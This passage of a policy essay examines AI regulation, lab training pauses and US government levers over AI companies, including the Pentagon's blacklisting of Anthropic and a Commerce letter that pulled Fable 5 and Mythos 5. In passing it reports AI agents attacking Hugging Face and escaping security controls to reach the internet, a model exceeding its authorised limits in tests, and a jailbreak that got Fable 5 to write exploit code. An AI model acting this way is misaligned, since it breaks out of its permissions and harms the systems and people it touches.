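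Meanwhile, other states have added rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the trade group CCIA asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Law360 reported in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* that a federal court had refused xAI's request to block a Californian law on disclosing training data, and that xAI had appealed by July. ABC News found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that six months after Trump's warning, states were regulating AI more.

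The federal campaign is therefore a real attempt to loosen rules, with competition as its stated reason, but so far it has mostly failed. The wish for one national rulebook would probably exist even without China. CCIA, a trade group, claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, $561 billion of it in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, but it gives the group an argument for fewer rules that doesn't depend on a foreign rival.

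### Europe postpones while China adds rules

The EU's AI Act requires safeguards such as risk management and human oversight for "high-risk" uses of AI, including hiring and credit decisions. Most of these requirements were due to take effect in August 2026. An amending law has delayed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amending law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

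Competition was part of the background to the postponement. In an April 2025 action plan, which Abiri cites, the European Commission aimed to make Europe a global leader in AI and stressed its need to become more competitive. But the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were also late, and enforcing the rules without them would have been difficult even if Europe had no American or Chinese rivals. A second postponement after the standards are ready would be much stronger evidence that Europe is delaying its rules to keep up with those rivals.

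The delay eased the timetable for everyday uses of AI but did not change the part of the Act that matters most for a capability jump. In August 2026, the same summer as the delay, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, including frontier labs, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It is unclear whether the Commission will use this power, and the labour research suggests watching enforcement more closely than the text of the Act.

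China has also been adding rules. It has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and in July 2026 it introduced rules for AI services that imitate human companions. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable some of their customised agents. China's regulation weakens the argument that America must deregulate to match it.

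Chinese rules don't necessarily make the strongest Chinese models safe. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying document mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the company may have run tests and kept them private. Outsiders couldn't tell. Transformer argued that the silence strengthened the case for American companies to cut corners too, so DeepSeek's secrecy could lower safety standards even if the company had been careful.

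### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary commitment to apply stronger safeguards to more capable models. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the February 2026 version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

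The change may have a more innocent explanation. Before it happened, Karnofsky (2024) described company commitments of this kind, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, as early attempts that a company tries out, finds faults in and revises. He thought critics should worry less about missing rigour and ask how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve open questions, and on that view a rewrite could be a good sign.

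That explains why Anthropic rewrote its policy, but not why it made the pause depend on its lead. A lab might learn from experience that a test is unreliable or a threshold is in the wrong place, but its lead has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. This case fits the definition of a race to the bottom better than any other here, because the company made its own rule depend on its rivals' progress. OpenAI had already done something similar in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions included publicly acknowledging the change and judging that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

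### The pauses of August to November

Two leading labs paused some of their training in the second half of 2026, which suggests that competition is weaker than those clauses imply. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks in August. It did so after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks at about the same time.

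In September an OpenAI model got past security controls and reached the internet without permission, and the company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. It later said that the pause had hurt its ability to compete, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, published two months later, lists the halted rollout among the year's incidents and mentions no later release. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the news, but fear of falling behind did not stop OpenAI from holding back a nearly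 finished product. Caution may have been in its commercial interest, though, because a company whose agents have already broken into other people's systems risks lawsuits and new laws.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company also promised that for the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use that model to improve the abilities of later ones. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), though smaller internal research continues and will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models,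 Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial. He said that a few months at most usually separate one American lab from another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months, WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On his figures, the delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, and perhaps half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

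Nobody outside Anthropic can check those dates, as Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. It adds that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for the company to resume. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, which listed the delay as a risk to investors. The announcement was therefore less new but more believable, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing the products that earn it money, with two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

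Competition still limits how far the pauses go. Amodei wrote that stopping AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. OpenAI also appears to feel pressure from rivals, since it asked for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones.

Amodei believes that rivalry can also raise standards. When one of Anthropic's responsible practices persuades a recruit to join, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but notes that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. OpenAI matched Anthropic's September offer to admit independent evaluators, but according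 to Mowshowitz, neither company has given them the full employee-like access it promised, because of the need to protect trade secrets.

### Would looser rules buy security?

Abiri, a law professor, accepts for the sake of argument that nations are racing and asks whether deregulation helps them win. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it does, and says this belief rests on three assumptions: that rules substantially slow innovation, that the speed gained by removing them produces a lasting lead, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer.

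Against the first, Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that fast, a country gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. But the gap in test scores doesn't measure how many months ahead America is, and Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months suggests that it still has a lead to lose. Believers in what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine would add that a lead of a few months might be enough if AI started to improve itself. Abiri's evidence predates any such acceleration, so it can't rule that out.

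On the second assumption, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". The review he cites supports a more modest claim, that environmental rules usually cost little. Even that may not apply to AI, where a delay of months can matter more than higher costs.

His third argument is the strongest. He expects that without oversight, AI will spread disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term and later make biological weapons accessible to small groups. In the long run, he expects states to rush to deploy systems they can't control. These dangers can come from a country's own models, so beating China wouldn't remove them. The break-ins by American labs' models in 2026 are early examples. Domestic rules reduce the danger but don't remove it, because they can't stop a foreign developer from releasing a dangerous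 model.

The counterargument is that rules shrink a lead, part of which Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety. Amodei described a similar plan in a February 2025 interview covered by Xataka in *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, with export controls on chips to preserve a two-year American lead. He now estimates that the lead is at most a year, but he is still using some of it for safety.

Some rules would shorten a lead over Chinese labs much more than others. Publishing a safety plan, admitting an auditor or reporting an incident takes staff time but barely delays training. The FRONTIER Act would originally have restrained the states in those three areas. Amodei's own proposal would cause a much longer delay, because it would legally require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. If Chinese labs didn't wait, each such model could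 use up between a sixth and a half of the lead he describes. Competition is therefore a serious argument against mandatory waiting periods, but a weak one against the disclosure laws that states have passed.

### Is the race partly a story?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the US-China race is partly fictional. But he grants, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI might at some point let whoever is ahead make their advantage permanent. Rendall and his co-authors also doubt that China is racing.

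Washington has considerably loosened its limits on chip sales to China, even though the two countries are racing to develop AI. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, though none had yet shipped. Yet when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

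If the rivalry is exaggerated, better information could remove some of the pressure, which wouldn't work if both governments really were sprinting for superintelligence.

### Who gains from regulation?

Some critics suspect that calls for regulation serve the companies that make them. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to suit itself, often by making compliance too expensive for newcomers. David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in 2025, saying it spread fear to get the rules it wanted. The critics gained evidence in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the part on preemption. UA.News describes the episode in a longer Chinese version of its article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. That version also reports that the labs have a financial motive,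 since each new model costs more than the last and a slower race would make it easier for them to profit.

Several details count against the charge. Amodei now says that federal law should be a minimum which states may exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from being sued for harm. A company trying to avoid state rules and lawsuits would want the opposite. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, which spares most start-ups. Amodei also wants to exempt companies well behind the frontier, but he leaves regulators to set the threshold. If they set it too low, or fail to raise it as compute gets cheaper, smaller companies and open-weight developers could have to follow rules meant for the largest companies.

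The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, and that business loses influence when voters start to care about an issue. Voters do care about AI. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Opposition to regulation is also self-interested. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the case for a slowdown, and his company would sell fewer chips if one happened.

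Regulatory capture is still possible under a well-meant law. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's statute and keeps a separate scaling policy of its own, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that companies will file one document for the regulator and follow another. If the labs agreed among themselves to slow down, competition law might treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

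## How can a government take control of an AI company?

Through soft nationalisation, a government can decide who uses a company's models, what they may do with them and when a new one comes out. Cheng and Katzke describe a government gradually increasing its control over frontier labs through policy levers such as oversight, security rules, shareholdings, limits on customers and control of compute. As security worries grow, the US government uses more of these levers, until there is no clear line between regulation and nationalisation.

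They expect a government to take ownership only as a last resort, because it mostly wants control over military and security uses and can get that with lighter measures. A government convinced that superintelligence was close might care much less about the drawbacks of ownership. But officials would probably take years to become convinced, and they would try the lighter measures in the meantime.

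| Means | What the state gains | Main limit in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing and commitments | Early knowledge of a model | The company can refuse |
| Contract terms | Use of the model | Either side can walk away |
| Equity stake | Profits, and sometimes a vote or veto | The owners must agree to the deal |
| Export controls | A veto over foreign users | Using a model may not count as an "export" |
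| Blacklisting | Pressure on the company | Free speech, due process, and loss of the model |
| Defense Production Act order | Use of the model, or information about it | The company may not have to make a new product |
| Ownership | Every decision, and the profits | Congress must authorise it and the state must pay |

### Requests, contracts and shares

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). A developer can decline, but it may hesitate because the government could take stronger measures. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

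As a customer, the state can bargain over what a model will do for it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Contracts of this size give the state little influence over a company that can easily raise money elsewhere. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

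Owning shares in a company doesn't always give a government both profits and control. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paying with grants that Intel had won but not yet received. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel. That share carries no right to profits but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. The government could demand it because the Japanese company Nippon Steel needed government approval to buy US Steel.

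Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said after the Intel deal that similar ones could follow in other industries. Frontier labs would be harder to buy into. Investors valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars after its listing, so a tenth of it would cost over $100 billion. A golden share would cost almost nothing, but the government would have to offer something in return, such as approving a merger or lifting an export restriction. A state that held ordinary shares would profit from a lab's growth, which would give it a reason to be lenient on safety rules.

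### Orders and seizure

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners. Blacklisting stops agencies, and often their contractors, from using a supplier. It works best as a threat, because a state that carries it out loses access to the supplier's product.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. President Biden also used it in 2023 to order labs to report on their training and safety tests, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. If a lab refused to sell the military access to an existing model, the government could use the Act to get it. The Act's power to force the lab to remove the model's restrictions is much less clear. Its regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't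 supply, and a lab could argue that an unrestricted model is a different product. The lab could also argue that being forced to train one would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment generally forbids.

The main precedent on outright seizure dates from the Korean War. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' own managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, 55 days after his order. No law authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected giving the president such a power in labour disputes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress is silent and weakest when he acts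 against its will.

*Youngstown* restrains a president who acts alone, but it does not stop Congress from allowing a takeover. A 1948 law still lets the president seize the plant of a company that refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress wrote the law with factories in mind, and it is doubtful whether an AI model counts as the "articles or materials" it covers.

Even if Congress approves a takeover, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally market value, for property it takes. For Anthropic alone that would be more than a trillion dollars. Courts rarely treat a rule that merely lowers a company's value as a taking, so telling a lab whom it may serve costs the Treasury almost nothing. This difference in cost is probably the best reason to expect soft nationalisation before ownership. Soft control must still comply with the First Amendment,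 which forbids the government to punish a company for its opinions, and with the Fifth, which requires due process, usually meaning notice and a chance to respond.

### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. It later demanded the right to use them for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then proposed invoking the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its technology, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology.

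Days later he changed course. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a "supply-chain risk". Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, yet he wanted the company to keep serving the military for up to six months. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* notes this tension.

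On 3 March Hegseth made formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. One of the written determinations took 16 days to reach the company, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the broad measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

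On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage military purchasing during a war and saw the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained" financial risk.

The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

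| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Due process | Violated | Satisfied |
| Result | Broad measures struck down | Pentagon may exclude Claude |

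The courts split largely because Lin's statute refers to an "adversary" and the D.C. judges' statute refers to "any person". The D.C. judges held that theirs covers a supplier with no hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that they did not say Lin had misread hers. The judges also resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

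The two courts disagreed about the motive behind the same events. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin called the government's record "slim". She thought the government was inconsistent in treating Anthropic as a saboteur after proposing to compel its help, and while officials were still discussing the use of its new Mythos model. She rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim, the one closest to *Youngstown*, according to Law & Crime. Claims against several agencies that had taken no final action also failed.

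The D.C. majority relied on Claude's refusal of some tasks from government users. Anthropic had also questioned whether its contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed, MeriTalk reported. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version after delivery, but the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

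That reasoning could apply to almost any lab, since developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. She thought Congress had meant the law for sabotage by foreign adversaries. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* notes that the ruling may turn the statute against domestic suppliers whose restrictions hinder the government.

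The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. The petition was still pending then, and the Pentagon's exclusion remained in force.

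Blacklisting was fast and hard to undo. Lin's first order came 23 days after the formal designations, but her final ruling took nearly six months. By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google. Lin did not require it to return to Anthropic, and the Constitution gives no company a right to government business. Anthropic estimated its lost business at billions of dollars, but investors still valued the company at over a trillion dollars.

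Hegseth didn't get the contract terms he wanted from Anthropic either. Government pressure may have a larger effect on Anthropic's competitors. If they win military work by accepting uses that Anthropic refused, the pressure will have weakened safeguards much as a commercial race does.

### One letter switches off two models

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic or lived in the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both versions for everyone within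 hours.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too.

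Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, removing Fable 5 barely hindered attackers who wanted that code. But these are the company's own tests, and they don't show what else a better jailbreak might have unlocked. Export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for the assessment work. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the center agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The letter gave no details of the danger, which made the two accounts harder for outsiders to judge.

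The legal basis was untested. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in listed countries, including China and Russia, yet it covered foreigners of every nationality.

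*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay from the Harvard Law Review, doubts that a foreigner who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a user never sees the model's weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The department might reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The essay responds that the same rule exempts the machine-readable form of software, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

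Rozenshtein found the order more plausible, because a model's answer might count as controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. One user of the models sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before a court could settle the matter.

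Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government evaluators and provide a large amount of compute for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had also agreed to report malicious activity and help develop standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). In his letter, he reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to Noqta, a small Tunisian outlet. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

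In 18 days, the government obtained much of the early access that its executive order of 2 June had only invited companies to give, along with a threat it could use again. That makes the directive a clearer case of soft nationalisation than the Pentagon's blacklisting, which ended a relationship. The directive also hurt people outside the dispute. American users lost access to the models even though it concerned only foreigners. Businesses had to find every internal tool that relied on the models, as the National Law Review advised at the time. The directive also shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped to fix the problem.

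The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. In June the company's own servers were such a chokepoint, and the order worked within hours. Such an order would not stop people from running a model whose weights they had already downloaded.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei called for such a power, with protection against political favouritism. Some of the letter's critics therefore accepted the power but objected to how Commerce used it.

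### A voluntary accord with threats behind it

Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The Associated Press reported that the signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

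On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to advise on federal oversight, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said that at its first meeting the group set out a way to make sure companies carry out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group has 120 days to report, so its deadline is about the start of February 2027. Its charter reportedly covers whether labs should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards.

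Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reported that he cited tests in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The comparison overstates the powers of the task force, which can recommend rules but cannot punish anyone for breaking the accord. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the task force because Congress had not authorised it.

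Its members do have power in their other jobs. Hegseth belongs to the group, and one of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who said when the D.C. Circuit ruled that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments. Another is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a lab that broke a public safety promise might face legal trouble after all. After the events of June, a company would have good reason to take the group's requests seriously.

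### China's quieter means of control

The Chinese government uses many of the same methods, but it faces fewer legal obstacles and has more of these methods in place before a dispute begins. State-backed funds hold small "special management shares" in some technology companies. In 2021, one fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The stake resembles the golden share in US Steel, but the Chinese state can use it to influence what a media and AI company publishes.

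Chinese companies must also let Communist Party members organise at work, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to help intelligence agencies. Since 2023, public AI services that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment. The Chinese state can therefore use standing rules to learn about a model and keep it off the market, whereas the US government in 2026 depended on voluntary tests and an improvised letter.

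Chinese companies have little protection if they fall out with the authorities. In November 2020, days after Jack Ma publicly criticised financial regulators, the authorities halted the record stock-market listing of Ant Group, the company he founded. An American court might have asked whether this was retaliation, as Lin did in Anthropic's case, but a Chinese court was unlikely to.

The main restraint on Beijing is economic. It needs private companies to compete with American labs, and its campaign against technology firms after 2020 scared off investors. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma, to try to restore confidence. Governments can also direct less in practice than their formal powers suggest, because officials who can appoint a director or demand a file may not understand what a lab has built.

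### What European states could do

European governments can take control of companies quickly. In a single day, Saturday 12 April 2025, the British Parliament passed a law letting ministers direct the Chinese-owned British Steel to keep its furnaces running. The government gained control of the plant without buying it. Truman lacked this kind of law when he seized American steel mills in 1952.

Britain could in principle do the same with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns the lab, and much of the computing infrastructure it relies on is abroad. Taking over the London office would achieve little unless Britain also obtained the model weights and the chips to run them.

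The Netherlands had a similar problem after September 2025, when it used a 1952 law to issue an order giving itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch minister suspended the order in November.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it in Europe. The Commission can't use these powers to secure access to a model. When Commerce sent its letter in June, European customers lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, and their governments had no say in the decision.

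France has more influence over Mistral, a Paris lab. France's public investment bank holds shares in the lab, and the government can block foreign purchases of sensitive companies. This could guarantee France a supplier that the US government can't cut off by sending a letter, though for now France would have to accept a weaker model.

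## Is a government-led project likely, and would it be safer?

In 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off two models and excluded the company from Pentagon work, but labs still decided what to train and when. In a government-led project, officials would make those decisions, including when training starts and stops, and the government would acquire the finished model.

### What eleven forecasters expected

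*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a 2025 workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The organisers asked them to assume that someone in the United States builds the first AI system that makes research on algorithms ten times as fast by the end of 2035, and to estimate the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire it. The participants' median estimates averaged 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%.

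The definition was strict enough to exclude a case where the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and could stop it at any time, but the company kept the model. A law making companies hand over a copy of any militarily important model wouldn't count either, because the government would have had no say in the training. The two arrangements together might count.

The 34% is also conditional on the system arriving in America by 2035. If the chance of that is 50%, the chance of a successful government-led project by then is about 17%.

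| Form of project | Average estimate | What the government does | A doubt that participants raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | Coordinates two or more labs | Rival companies may work together badly |
| Single contractor | 9% | Hires one willing lab | It would have to pick a winner |
| Government lab | 4% | Builds the system itself from start to finish | Its labs lack chips and, above all, staff |
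| Nationalisation | 4% | Takes over a private project partway through | Officials may not recognise the decisive training run until it is over |
| Compulsion | 3% | Forces one lab to build the system | Labs are trying to build it anyway |

Nationalisation and compulsion add up to only 7%, so participants mostly expected a project that companies would join by agreement. But a lab that signed a contract because the government pressured it would still count as a voluntary contractor under the workshop's rules.

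If a government-led project built the system, participants estimated a 46% chance that the armed forces or an intelligence agency would control it. National security would be the main motive for such a project, and the Pentagon has a large budget. But the Department of Energy has more supercomputers and long experience of running laboratories with private partners, and military control might shut out the foreign researchers the leading labs rely on.

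The organisers also showed participants data on 35 American innovations. Governments had led the development of 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious scientific technologies, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies and 23% of the notable AI advances. Weighting the five groups equally gave a 59% chance for the system in question. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but the average estimate was still far below 59%. There was some reason for the lower estimates, since past AI work is the closest comparison and has the lowest government share, and one participant pointed out that government-led projects have become rarer since the Cold War. The forecasting site Metaculus gave only a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI", though its question used different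 terms.

Eleven people's guesses are weak evidence, and they barely changed after three hours of discussion. But they do count against claims that a government-led project is inevitable or absurd. Aschenbrenner, for example, predicted in 2024 that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

### What the events of 2026 change

None of the government's actions in 2026 meets the workshop's definition. The June letter restricted who could use finished models, and the White House accord leaves training to the companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training later in the year, they decided for themselves when to resume.

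Three participants had expected the government to acquire a system only after a company had built it and shown its importance, and the events of June fit that pattern. One also doubted that a system's skill at AI research would impress officials much. A report about cyberattacks prompted the government to act in June. The letter showed that the government can act fast, but sending a letter takes far less organisation than merging several labs.

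Private funding now makes a government-led project less likely. Anthropic's stock-market listing raised about 40% as much as the $200 billion research portfolio that Congress manages, according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). A lab with that much money doesn't need a government contract. Some officials do want a share of the companies. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Adam Thierer, R Street Institute, 2026) cites reports that senior members of the Trump administration held preliminary talks with labs about acquiring shares or splitting profits. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies. Owning shares wouldn't by itself meet the workshop's definition of a government-led project, although an owner with half the votes could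 probably control decisions about training.

So the year's events raised the odds of heavy government influence more than the odds of a government-led project. That could change quickly if a rival stole a leading model's weights or China caught up, because participants thought coercion was more likely if America seemed to be losing.

### Is one project harder to steal from?

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. This is a good argument for that help, but the government could give it to several labs without merging them.

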